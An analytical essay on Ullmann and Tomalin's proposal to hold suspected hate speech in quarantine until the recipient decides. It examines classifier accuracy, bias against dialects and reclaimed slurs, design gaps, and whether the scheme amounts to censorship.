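# Ullmann and Tomalin's proposal to quarantine online hate speech

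## What did Ullmann and Tomalin propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Quarantining is a proposed way of dealing with hate speech on social media. Software would hold back a message suspected of being hate speech, without publishing or deleting it, and warn the person it was aimed at, who would then decide whether to read it and whether to let it appear. Ullmann and Tomalin (2019), in *Quarantining online hate speech*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where quarantine has been a common defence against malicious software since the late 1980s.

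Stefanie Ullmann, a linguist, and Marcus Tomalin, an engineer, both worked at the University of Cambridge when they wrote their article. Ullmann was at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), and Tomalin was at the engineering department's Machine Intelligence Laboratory. According to CRASSH, Tomalin has also been a Director of Studies for Philosophy since 2007. The article appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* on 14 October 2019 and in print in 2020. It came out of "Giving Voice to Digital Democracies", a project on the social impact of AI that communicates in language, such as virtual assistants. The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation funded the project, which joined CRASSH in October 2018. In the article, Ullmann and Tomalin describe what platforms could do with detection software once it had improved. They present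 no experiment or working system.

### What counts as hate speech

Ullmann and Tomalin use the term "hate speech" broadly and with reservations. They take their definition from a 2018 survey of detection research by Paula Fortuna and Sérgio Nunes, who define hate speech as language that attacks or demeans people, or incites violence or hatred against them, because of a group characteristic such as religion, origin or sexual orientation. Subtle wording and jokes can qualify. The list of characteristics is open-ended, which suits a philosophical discussion better than a computer program, because someone has to decide which groups count before the program can look for attacks on them.

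Lawmakers have settled that in very different ways. In the post *Hard Questions*, Allan (2017), then Facebook's head of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, contrasted Germany, where posting incitement to hatred can bring a police raid, with the United States, where the constitution protects even the vilest speech. Ullmann and Tomalin write that being an immigrant is not a protected characteristic in UK law, so threatening language directed at immigrants is not strictly hate speech there, though it may still be a crime. They cite no statute for this, and the gap may be smaller in practice, because abuse of immigrants often also targets their nationality or ethnic group. By contrast, the definition adopted by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which The Open University reprints in *Guidelines and Definitions of Hate Speech on Social Media Platforms*, explicitly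 names migrants and people of immigrant origin.

The platforms' own rules differed too. By 2019 Facebook had added "some protections for immigration status" to a list that already included race, religion and sexual orientation. Twitter's list also included age, which was missing from Facebook's. YouTube named eleven characteristics, including veteran status, so a video demeaning veterans as a group could break YouTube's rules without breaking Facebook's. Some researchers have given up on the term "hate speech" and prefer "dangerous speech" or "extreme speech", partly because "hate speech" puts so much weight on one emotion.

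### How Facebook handled a hateful post

Ullmann and Tomalin take Facebook as their main example of how platforms dealt with such messages. Their diagram of the procedure, which they adapted from Allan's post, has these steps:

1. A user posts a message, and it appears on the site.
2. Another user reads it and finds it offensive.
3. That second user reports it to Facebook.
4. Facebook receives an alert and refers the message to its moderators.
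5. The moderators assess the message against Facebook's policy.
6. If they judge it to be hate speech, they remove it. If not, it stays.

Under reactive moderation, a platform reviews a post only after it has appeared and a user has complained, so a message that nobody reports stays visible, whatever it contains. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators in 2019, according to Ullmann and Tomalin. In 2017, Allan wrote that users were reporting millions of posts a week for violations of every kind, and that in April and May of that year Facebook deleted around 66,000 posts a week that users had reported as hate speech. That figure counts only posts that were reported and deleted, so it does not show how much hate speech went unreported.

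Twitter and YouTube also relied mainly on users' reports and human reviewers. Ullmann and Tomalin mention several exceptions. In March 2019, after a terrorist in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed an attack on Facebook, the company announced that it would block and remove white supremacist content. Reddit had been able to quarantine whole communities since 2015, with a human administrator deciding any appeal. Twitter sometimes covered a potentially sensitive image with a warning and let the recipient choose whether to look, which is the closest example in the article to a working precedent for the proposal.

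The diagram rests on a company's description from June 2017, which was more than two years old when the article came out. Even in 2017, Allan mentioned experiments with software that hid the most obviously toxic comments. The diagram is best read as a simplified picture of the usual route.

### What was wrong with waiting for complaints

Ullmann and Tomalin call such methods "Too Little Too Late". They object that the procedure cannot start until somebody has read the message and taken offence. Removal may spare later readers but does nothing for the person who has already been threatened or demeaned. They quote the legal scholar Charles Lawrence, who in 1990 compared hearing a racial slur directed at oneself to a slap in the face, an injury that is immediate. Ullmann and Tomalin also count moderators among those harmed, since moderators read hundreds of disturbing messages a day so that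 others don't have to.

Ullmann and Tomalin draw on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that moral judgement should attend to the person affected by an action at least as closely as to the decisions of the person acting. By that standard, a platform could follow a careful and fair review procedure and still fail the people it was supposed to protect. They rely on earlier work for the claim that hateful messages cause psychological damage, and they do not measure that damage themselves or estimate how much of it a faster response would prevent. In the University of Cambridge's press release about the article, *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers*, Tomalin said that anonymous abuse was also deterring women and people from minority groups from entering public life or staying in it.

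The other complaint is about the power to decide what counts as hate speech. A company that removes hate speech has to define it and rule on individual cases, and in 2019 the large platforms did this largely on their own authority, although they had signed a code of conduct with the European Commission. The British government had proposed a regulator with powers to enforce a duty of care, but Ullmann and Tomalin thought that approach was also reactive. Tomalin criticized this power more sharply outside the article. In the press release he spoke of people's dislike of an "unelected corporation or micromanaging government" deciding what they may say to each other, and in the magazine Cambridge Catalyst he questioned whether such corporations should be "self-appointed gatekeepers" of speech.

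In both of Allan's own examples, somebody had to weigh the circumstances because a rule alone could not have settled the case. Russians and Ukrainians have long had slang names for each other, and after conflict broke out in 2014, people in both countries began reporting the other side's word as hate speech. Facebook decided to take both words down, which was at first unpopular with both sides. In the other example, the American activist Shaun King posted hate mail he had received in order to condemn it. Facebook removed the post, then restored it and apologised.

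Addressing either of these complaints makes the other worse. A platform that removes messages before anyone has complained protects recipients better but takes more power over speech, while removing less gives up some of that power and leaves recipients less protected. Quarantining is meant to address both complaints by acting early but leaving the decision to the recipient, though whether that is enough to avoid censorship is open to dispute.

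### How software sorts messages

To hold back a hateful message before anyone has read it, a platform can't rely on offended users to notice it and needs software that can detect it. The usual tool is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort messages into categories such as hateful and not hateful.

To train a classifier, people first read a large collection of messages and label each one. The program then finds features of the text, such as words and combinations of words, that tend to go with one label or the other. In a 2017 system that Ullmann and Tomalin describe, Davidson and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled tweets and logistic regression, which gives every feature a numerical weight and combines the weights into a probability. During training, the program adjusts the weights until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Some systems also use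 information about the sender, such as their earlier posts. The trained classifier gives each new message a confidence score from 0 to 1, with a higher score for messages it rates as more likely to be hateful. The designers choose a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores above it.

Suppose 100 messages arrive and 10 are hateful. The classifier flags 12 messages, of which 8 are hateful and 4 are harmless. Its recall, the share of truly hateful messages that it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are truly hateful, is 8 out of 12, or about 67%. The 4 harmless messages are false positives. Lowering the threshold would probably catch one or both of the hateful messages that got through, but it would also produce more false positives. In a quarantine, a missed message reaches its target without warning, while a false positive causes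 somebody's harmless message to be held back.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of all the content users produced in a quarter. Because this figure is a share of everything posted, it does not give the precision, which would show what share of removals were mistaken. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% could mean a hundred million or more wrongful removals.

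Blocking every message that contains a word from a list of slurs, roughly as early systems did, is simpler but has poor recall for hatred in plain language and poor precision for words with an innocent use. Ullmann and Tomalin illustrate the method's failure with a tweet by the comedian Kevin Hart, who wrote that if he caught his son playing with his daughter's doll's house, he would break it over the boy's head and tell him to stop because it was gay. The only word there that a list might catch is "gay", which is not an insult in itself and which people use with pride. The hostility lies in the sentence as a whole. A racist death threat need not contain a slur either, according to the University of Cambridge release. Lists can also flag harmless messages, since a common insult for women is also a dog breeder's ordinary term for a female dog.

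A classifier can take more of the sentence into account, but it depends on labels from people who disagree. Researchers usually pay large numbers of online workers to label messages, which makes quality hard to control. Even when everyone uses the same written definition, one reader sees satire where another sees an attack. Allan discusses a short slogan that could be an insult to gay people, an attempt to reclaim the insult, a call to burn flags or, to a British reader, advice against smoking. Readers can't tell which from the words alone. When sensible readers would label a message differently, the classifier has no settled answer to learn, and its recall and precision measure agreement with whichever people did the labelling.

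It is also hard to compare systems. One research team trains its program to find anti-Semitic statements and another to find abusive language of any kind, each using its own collection of messages, so the program with the higher score is not necessarily the better one. This is a reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures attached to the proposal.

### What platforms do now

Platform rules have changed since 2019. Meta rewrote its section on hate speech in January 2025, renaming it "hateful conduct", and the new version permits considerably more, according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025). Large platforms also no longer rely mainly on complaints to find offending posts. TikTok told the EU that it took down 96.3% of the content it removed for rule-breaking before any user reported it, according to Social Media Today, and *Meta plans to replace 90% of content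 review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026. How well this works is in dispute. Meta cited tests in which its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, but employees described the changeover as a "mess", according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which drew on the *Guardian*. Users' reports still matter for whatever the software misses, and platforms are still slow to review them. When monitors across the EU sent platforms 3,356 notices of suspected illegal hate speech, the platforms reviewed only 57.7% within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

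## How would the quarantine work, and how accurate must the software be?

### The spam filter as a model

Ullmann and Tomalin modelled their quarantine on Microsoft's email filter, Exchange Online Protection. The filter rates how likely each incoming message is to be spam, and the mail server can add its own rating. If either rating reaches a set value, say five, the filter moves the message to a central holding area and deletes it after 15 days. Ullmann and Tomalin argue that platforms can treat hate speech in much the same way, because it is also a form of intentional harm and bots write some of it.

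The comparison with malware is imperfect. Malware does the same damage whoever sent it, and a technician can confirm this by running the file on an isolated computer. There is no such test for a hateful message, because the same words can be an attack from a stranger and a joke from a friend. Spam is a closer match, since people disagree about which advertisements they want, but an unwanted email usually concerns only the person who receives it. A comment under a public video has other readers, who also lose it if the recipient rejects it, and this raises the concern about censorship.

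The analogy with computer viruses fits evasion better. According to the University of Cambridge press release, the researchers expected a permanent arms race. There was already evidence of one. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) reports a 2018 finding that adding a positive word such as "love" to an offensive post was enough to evade Perspective API, a widely used detector from a Google subsidiary.

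### One message, step by step

The American skier Gus Kenworthy came out as gay in October 2015, and users then bombarded his YouTube channel with homophobic slurs. Ullmann and Tomalin use a comment on a video he posted in 2018 as their example. With a quarantine, the comment would take this route:

1. The sender submits the comment.
2. The classifier scores it. If the score is low, the comment appears as usual.
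3. If the score is high, the system holds the comment and alerts Kenworthy. The alert gives the sender's username, the suspected type of hate speech (here, homophobic) and a reading on the Hate O'Meter, a dial that shows a score for the hidden message.
4. Kenworthy decides whether to read the comment and whether to let it appear.

Descriptions of the last step vary a little. In Ullmann and Tomalin's article, the recipient chooses whether to read the message and, after reading it, whether to allow it. The University of Cambridge release also mentions an option to delete it unseen. Tomalin's Cambridge Catalyst article, *Are you sure you want to post it?*, adds a warning to the sender, who has to confirm before the message goes any further.

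The username shown in the alert is a weak point. It is "White Dragon" in the article's example, but senders choose their own usernames, so an abuser could put the insult there and the recipient would see it in the alert.

### Who gets the alert

Ullmann and Tomalin outline three versions of the system and say that others are possible.

| Method | Who gets an alert | Whose consent the message needs | Friction |
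|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartite | The sender and the direct recipient | Both of them, before anyone else can see it | Lowest in total |
| Multipartite | The sender, the direct recipient and every later reader | Sender and recipient to post it, then each reader to open it | Highest in total |
| Elective | Users who have asked for protection from that type of hate speech | Each of those users, to open it | Each user chooses |

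Suppose the system flags a post that 5,000 other people later see, and its sender and recipient both let it through. The Bipartite Method produces two alerts and the Multipartite Method 5,002. If one reader in ten has asked for protection, the Elective Method produces about 500. These interruptions may be worthwhile if the post is hate speech, and Ullmann and Tomalin suggest that the nuisance might also deter senders. But a false positive under the Multipartite Method makes thousands of people click through a warning to reach a harmless post.

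Under the Elective Method, users could choose on a settings page to be protected from racist, homophobic or sexist messages, or from all hate speech. Parents could set the level of protection for a child's account and use a password to check quarantined messages, much like the parental lock on the BBC's streaming service.

Ullmann and Tomalin test these methods on two awkward cases. In one, a neo-Nazi posts an anti-Semitic message on his own public feed, so he is both sender and direct recipient. In the other, he posts it on the public feed of a fellow neo-Nazi. Under the Bipartite Method, the message appears in both cases because everyone who gets to decide wants to spread it, and a Jewish reader who finds the feed gets no warning. Under the Multipartite Method, it also appears, but every reader sees a warning first. Under the Elective Method, only readers who have asked for protection from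 that kind of message see the warning.

The person who receives a message may not be the person it attacks. Kenworthy was both, and the proposal suits cases like his. But when people send hateful messages about a group to others who share their hatred, no member of that group has a say in whether the messages appear, whichever method the platform uses. Readers can look away or complain to the platform, as they could before, so the platform would still need its moderators and its own definition of hate speech.

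### What the design leaves open

The article is a sketch, and a platform that wanted to build the system would have to settle several matters for itself:

- Ullmann and Tomalin say that the system would hold a message for a finite period, but not how long that is or what happens if nobody answers. If the system then publishes the message, an abuser only has to wait. If it deletes the message, as the spam filter does, a harmless comment can disappear because somebody went on holiday.
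- A message can have several direct recipients. In a group of ten, one objection might be enough to block it, or it might take a majority.
- They mention that "other appropriate moderators" could decide instead of the recipient, without saying who or when. If these are the platform's employees, the company is back in charge of the decision.
- Somebody in Kenworthy's position might receive hundreds of alerts after a single video. Answering them one by one would be a burden in itself.
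- A recipient who deletes a death threat unseen may never know that there was something to report to the police.
- The sender of a wrongly flagged message has no stated way to appeal.

The default for unanswered messages probably matters most, since many people will ignore alerts, and for them the default is the policy.

### What the Hate O'Meter measures

Ullmann and Tomalin describe the dial as showing how severe a message is, from 0 for harmless to 1 for extremely harmful. They propose using the classifier's confidence score as the reading, but confidence and severity are different quantities. The University of Cambridge release also conflates them, calling the score a "likelihood" in one place and a "severity score" in another.

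In an invented example, the classifier gives a score of 0.98 to a feeble joke about a rival team's supporters. The joke includes a mild but well-known ethnic insult, and it scores high because nearly every training message with that word was labelled "hateful". A second invented message tells a man that the sender knows which door of the mosque he leaves by on Fridays. It contains no hostile word, and the classifier scores it 0.55. Both scores may be reasonable as measures of confidence, but on the dial the joke looks extremely harmful and the threat looks only moderately harmful. The release also suggests that users could set the dial like a sensitivity control. Someone who asked for alerts only above 0.6, hoping to hear only about serious abuse, would receive the threat without a warning.

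A classifier's hate score may not match how severe a message is. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tested a system that Ullmann and Tomalin discuss. The system gave its highest hate scores to tweets with several racial or homophobic slurs, but it classed a tweet saying that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States as neither hateful nor offensive. A designer could fix the dial by having people label messages for severity and training a second model on those labels. A simpler fix would be to tell users that the dial shows how sure the software is.

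### Sixty, eighty and ninety-one per cent

Ullmann and Tomalin report that a 2017 system built by Davidson and colleagues identified only 60% of hate speech, and they call this "only slightly better than random chance". Davidson and colleagues put this share, the system's recall, at 61%. The comparison with chance is unfair because it ignores how many tweets were wrongly flagged. The system sorted tweets into three categories (hateful, merely offensive and neither), and human coders had put only 5% of them in the hateful one. Someone who flagged tweets by tossing a coin would catch half of the hateful ones, but only 5% of the flagged tweets would be hateful. The system's precision, the share of its flagged tweets that were hateful, was 44%.

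A precision of 44% is poor for a quarantine, though, because more than half of the messages it held would not be hate speech. Ullmann and Tomalin do not mention this figure. The coders also tended to treat sexist slurs as merely offensive, so a quarantine trained on their labels would let through much of the abuse of women that Tomalin wanted to stop.

According to the University of Cambridge release, Tomalin's laboratory had since raised accuracy to 80%. The release doesn't specify which measure of accuracy the laboratory used or which messages it tested the software on, so it is hard to know what had improved.

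The highest figure comes from a demonstration app that Nicholas Foong, a fourth-year engineering student supervised by Tomalin, built in 2020. CRASSH quotes Foong as saying that the system correctly identifies "up to 91% of offensive posts". This figure is again a recall, and it covers offensive posts, which may be a wider category than hateful ones. The announcement does not include a false-positive rate. The app took up 9 MB and ran on an Android phone without an internet connection, so it could check messages without sending them to an external server. It blurred posts in a simulated feed until the user chose to read them. This demonstrates the part of the proposal that lets recipients decide whether to read a post, but does not test what happens when they can also stop it from appearing.

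### Why the same software suits some users better than others

We can't tell from a recall of 91% how often an alert would be right, because that also depends on how much of what a person receives is hate speech. Suppose a classifier catches 91% of hateful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The 5% is an assumption, since Foong's false-positive rate is unknown. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 messages if 0.29%, 2% or 50% of them were hateful. The 0.29% comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), for which native speakers labeled representative samples of the tweets posted on one day in September 2022.

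| | 0.29% hateful | 2% hateful | 50% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages held | 26 | 182 | 4,550 |
| Harmless messages held | 499 | 490 | 250 |
| All messages held | 525 | 672 | 4,800 |
| Share of held messages that are hateful | 5% | 27% | 95% |
| Hateful messages missed | 3 | 18 | 450 |

At the rate of hate speech found on Twitter, nineteen out of twenty alerts to an ordinary user would be false alarms, and people would probably soon dismiss them without looking. For someone facing a campaign of abuse, nearly every alert would be right, although 450 hateful messages would still arrive without an alert. This is a reason to offer the quarantine to heavily targeted people who want it, as the Elective Method could, rather than switch it on for everyone.

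Tests on ordinary tweets support the pessimistic end of the table. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available classifiers on tweets from the same day in eight languages and four countries. The best classifier's precision and recall did not both exceed 50% in any language or country. Much of what it ranked as most hateful was merely rude. In the 2026 study, OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision.

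Classifiers were better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, and Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should have human reviewers check the highest-scoring posts. Under a quarantine, recipients would do this checking. Holding the top 3.2% of 10,000 ordinary tweets would produce 320 alerts, about 15 of them for hateful messages.

### Language models, dialect and reclaimed words

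Language models look better on the collections of messages researchers usually test them on, where hate speech is far more common than in real life. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. According to *PersonaHate* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 81% across four such collections. A classifier several hundred times smaller reached 77.5%, 1.1 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and worked about 96 times as fast. Speed matters because a quarantine has to score every message before it appears. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better, though they are unlikely to do so on messages that people disagree about how to label.

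The software's errors affect some groups of speakers more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier work by Sap and colleagues, who found that models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of this bias came from the people who labelled the training messages, since annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a message changed the verdicts of all four large language models tested.

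Commercial moderation services have similar trouble with content about the groups a quarantine is meant to protect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, with about five million queries. The services flagged too many replies that challenged hate speech and too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed hatred in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A quarantine built on such a service might hold back a fan's defence of Kenworthy and let a coded insult through. The 5% false-positive rate in the table is therefore probably too optimistic for someone like him.

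Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder for software to judge. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. They compared the answers with the majority view of people from the communities concerned. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, though it was built mainly for chatbot conversations. Another system, when told that reclaimed language was allowed, became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts but not much better at telling them apart.

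Community members do not agree among themselves either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge slurs aimed at their own communities, and agreement within each community was only slightly better than chance. This strengthens the case for quarantining, because no central rule could satisfy people who disagree so widely, while individual recipients could each apply their own standard. But a recipient decides only after the software has held the message, so senders who write in African American English or use reclaimed words would wait for permission more often than others.

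### Images with words on them

All the methods in the article analyse only text, and Ullmann and Tomalin warn that they can therefore miss hate speech that depends on images. Their example is a misogynistic meme posted on Facebook in 2013. Its caption could pass as light-hearted advice about family planning, and the violence is apparent only from the picture. Facebook left it up despite complaints, and a text classifier would have let it through.

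Software can now read a meme's picture and caption together. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), models that used both consistently beat models that used only one. The results are still modest. The best general-purpose model in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% of 354 memes correctly, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did barely better than chance. Smaller models did worse, and one open model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) caught only about a third of hateful memes. Foong's text classifier fitted on a phone, but *Small Cues, Big Consequences* warns that large models use so much computation on each meme that checking millions of them could become expensive.

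## Does leaving the decision to recipients avoid censorship?

Even a classifier that never made a mistake would leave open whether one person should be able to stop another person's message from appearing. Ullmann and Tomalin think that a quarantine deals with hate speech more ethically than existing methods do. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A hateful message injures its target as soon as the target reads it. This is Lawrence's comparison with a slap in the face.
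2. Moral judgement should attend to the person affected at least as closely as to the person acting, as Floridi holds. A method that starts only after the injury is therefore inadequate.
3. Platforms have other options besides leaving a message up and removing it.
4. A quarantine leaves senders free to write whatever they wish and lets recipients choose what they receive.
5. A quarantine therefore balances liberty and protection better than current practice does.

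There are options between publishing a message and deleting it. Ullmann and Tomalin point out that writers already soften slurs by replacing letters with asterisks or striking words out, but the message still appears in some form. A quarantine only postpones the choice between publishing and suppressing a message and gives that choice to someone else, so whether it avoids censorship depends largely on what that person can decide.

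Floridi's principle doesn't automatically favour the recipient either, because if the software holds back a harmless message, it also affects the sender and the people who would have read it.

### Does reading a hateful message injure people?

Lawrence, writing about racist insults on American campuses, thought that a face-to-face insult silenced its target instead of starting a discussion, because it left no time to reflect or reply. Researchers have since done a fair amount of work on exposure to hate, but little of it tests exactly that claim.

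In *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies. In experiments, exposure to hate increased depressive symptoms by 1.105 standard deviations. This is a large effect, meaning that the average person who saw hateful content would have more symptoms than roughly 87% of the people who did not. However, the estimate combines only two results. People who reported more exposure were also slightly less satisfied with their lives (by 0.186 standard deviations, from three results), but those studies were correlational, and unhappy people may notice more hate.

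The review does not settle whether Lawrence was right, because it deals mainly with people who come across hatred of a group in the media, while he was concerned with people who are insulted directly. It also found no sign that exposure produced negative emotions about the content, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison to a slap in the face, at least for bystanders.

Exposure also harmed readers' views of other people. Across eight experimental results, it made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative by 0.414. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.824, so the true effect could be close to nothing or quite large. Trust between groups fell by 0.308, though this comes from only two results. These findings are a problem for the quarantine, because a reader who becomes more prejudiced after seeing a message probably won't feel injured by it and has no reason to refuse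 it.

The alert itself may also do some harm. Kenworthy would learn that a stranger had sent him homophobic abuse, even if he never read it. But unlike someone insulted to their face, he would have time to prepare himself or ask a friend to look. Stanford Law School's *Good Speech*, an essay on racist speech at universities, defends regulating vilifying speech that students cannot anticipate or avoid. It would not regulate announced rallies, since minority students could stay away or organise a counter-demonstration. By that reasoning, there is less cause to ban a hateful message behind a warning than the same message without one.

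### Positive and negative liberty

Ullmann and Tomalin describe the balance they want in terms of positive and negative liberty, a distinction that Isaiah Berlin made famous in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). In their usage, positive liberty is the sender's freedom to write, and negative liberty is the recipient's opportunity to choose messages.

Berlin's definitions nearly reverse these labels. He defines negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from other people, while positive liberty concerns who or what controls the person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that negative liberty is named for the absence of obstacles and positive liberty for the presence of something, such as self-mastery. Writing without anyone stopping you is therefore negative liberty. The recipient's choice is closer to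 positive liberty, because it puts recipients in charge of what reaches them. It also involves negative liberty, since abuse that drives people off a platform obstructs them. The mix-up may come from the popular shorthand of "freedom to" and "freedom from".

Ullmann and Tomalin's argument doesn't depend on the labels "positive liberty" and "negative liberty". They could simply say that senders' ability to write and recipients' ability to choose both matter. But using the labels correctly makes it easier to see what the sender loses. If a recipient's refusal keeps a message from appearing, the recipient has interfered with the sender, who has less negative liberty than before.

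Berlin would not have thought this decisive. He accepted that some people's liberty depends on restraining others, and that people have to haggle over where to draw the line. But he insisted that how much others interfere with a person is a separate question from who interferes, so a liberal-minded despot could leave people freer than a democracy does. Moving the decision from Facebook to Kenworthy changes who interferes with the sender, but the comment is missing from the page whether Kenworthy rejects it or Facebook deletes it.

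### A choice not to read and a veto over what others read

Accounts of the proposal conflict on whether a recipient's refusal stops a message from being published. In the flow diagram in Ullmann and Tomalin's article, a quarantined message is either posted or not posted after the recipient receives the alert, and they introduce quarantining as a form of "(potentially temporary) censorship". Tomalin writes in Cambridge Catalyst that the recipient decides whether the message "should appear or not", and CRASSH also says that the recipient can prevent it from appearing.

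In December 2019, however, the University of Cambridge announced a way to control exposure to hate "without resorting to censorship". Its press release quotes Tomalin as saying that the system "doesn't stop people posting or viewing what they like". That can be true only if a refusal hides the message only from the person who refuses. If it hides the message from everyone, the system stops people posting and stops others viewing. In the article itself, Ullmann and Tomalin are more careful and promise only that senders can write what they wish. But that freedom doesn't rule out censorship, because a government can let people write what they wish and still ban them from publishing it.

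In a private conversation, refusing to read a message has the same effect as blocking it, because there is no other reader. Blocking a public message also keeps it from other people. The Bipartite Method gives the recipient a veto over what everyone else can read. The Multipartite Method keeps that veto and adds a choice for each later reader. The Elective Method, as Ullmann and Tomalin describe it, lets users choose only for themselves, although their example of parental controls doesn't quite fit this description, because the parents decide whether a message appears on the child's feed.

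A veto is easiest to defend on the recipient's own page. YouTube channel owners can already delete comments under their videos, and commenters can post the deleted comments elsewhere. A veto is much harder to defend when the message is on the sender's own feed and only addresses the recipient.

Suppose a government minister calls a religious minority a disease. A voter replies in public, repeating the phrase and asking the minister to resign. The classifier flags the reply because of the phrase, just as commercial services wrongly flag some replies that challenge hate speech. The minister receives the alert and refuses to view the reply, and nobody else finds out that the voter objected. The minister could block only criticism that the software flags. But if it flagged 5% of harmless replies, a minister who received 10,000 of them could block 500, probably including many about race or religion.

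American libel law expects public figures to put up with more than private citizens. In *Dignity and Defamation*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron recounts the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling that public figures cannot recover damages unless they prove that someone made a false statement maliciously or recklessly. A platform could treat politicians similarly by letting them choose not to read a message but not veto it. Women in politics, whom Tomalin particularly wanted to help, could then avoid reading abuse, but everyone else would still see it.

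### Who decides which messages need permission

Tomalin wrote that automatic detection could pass responsibility for harmful messages to users "rather than to corporations or to governments". CRASSH goes further and says that neither would need to decide which messages are acceptable. This claim is too strong, because someone still has to define hate speech, find people to label the examples and set the threshold for quarantine. Those decisions determine whose messages are held until the recipient agrees to see them. Carlson and Cousineau (2020), in *Are You Sure You Want to View This Community?*, mention Ullmann and Tomalin's proposal and object that detection software is not entirely neutral, since it can reflect its engineers' view of what counts as hate speech.

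The best reply to the charge of censorship is that flagging a message is a smaller power than deleting it, because recipients can overrule a mistaken flag but users can rarely reverse a platform's decision to remove something. This safeguard works only if recipients look at the messages the software has held.

The worry about who controls the software would remain even if it became more accurate. The philosopher Maren Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, argues that improving these systems creates a moral dilemma. Platforms need better detection to remain usable, but a system that understands coded racism could also understand the coded language that dissidents in China or Iran use to avoid censorship. Governments already describe criticism as dangerous speech, and Russia has suppressed even small expressions of dissent as "defamation of the military". Behrensen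 concludes that there are also good reasons not to improve the software and to accept its flaws, because those flaws leave some room for resistance.

Quarantining adds to this danger because, besides a detector, it needs a system that holds messages before publication until somebody approves them. A government could have the requests for approval sent to a ministry instead of the recipient. But governments that censor can build such systems without help from researchers at Cambridge, and general language models can already search for many kinds of message that a user describes. Behrensen shows that repressive governments would want better detectors, but does not show how much hate-speech research would help them. Foong's app carries less of this risk than a central quarantine because it hides posts only on the recipient's own phone.

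### Making targets do the sorting

Carlson and Cousineau report that paid moderators regularly suffer panic attacks and other mental health problems because of the posts they review. A quarantine would pass some of this reading to the people under attack, who are not paid for it. Ullmann and Tomalin could answer that these people already receive the messages without warning, and that a quarantine at least lets them choose not to read them.

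However, a recipient cannot tell a false positive from abuse without opening it. In the earlier example of a campaign of abuse, finding the 250 harmless messages that the software held could mean opening 4,550 hateful ones. Deleting everything unseen would spare the recipient but lose the harmless messages, some of which might offer support. A friend or an assistant could sort the messages instead, but they would have to read the abuse.

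### When the sender and the recipient agree

Waldron thinks the main harm of hate speech is to people's standing as equal members of society, rather than the shock of reading it, and he bases his case for hate speech laws on that standing. He accepts that slurs wound people and credits Lawrence with showing how much. In a decent society, members of minorities can leave home in the morning without having to wonder whether others will humiliate or attack them. Waldron compares this assurance to street lighting, a public good that benefits each person individually, but no central utility can supply it because it depends on millions of ordinary people not undermining it. A public message that calls a group subhuman weakens the assurance for all its members, whoever the message was addressed to, and also shows other bigots that others share their views.

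Consent between two neo-Nazis does not reduce this harm. Ullmann and Tomalin could reply that warnings would protect other readers and that anyone could still ask the platform to remove the message. But sympathetic readers would click through the warning, and the quarantine was supposed to improve on removing messages after complaints.

This also makes the veto harder to give up. If Kenworthy refuses a homophobic comment and it never appears, other gay people who visit his page do not see it either, and its author cannot use the page to encourage like-minded people. Without the veto, his refusal would hide the comment only from him. That would restrict speech less, but the comment would still do the damage that Waldron describes.

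Waldron, however, would not decide the matter by whether a recipient felt offended. He wants the law to protect Muslims from the published allegation that they are all terrorists, but not from attacks on the Koran, even if those attacks distress them. Under quarantine, by contrast, a recipient can block a message for any reason once the software has flagged it.

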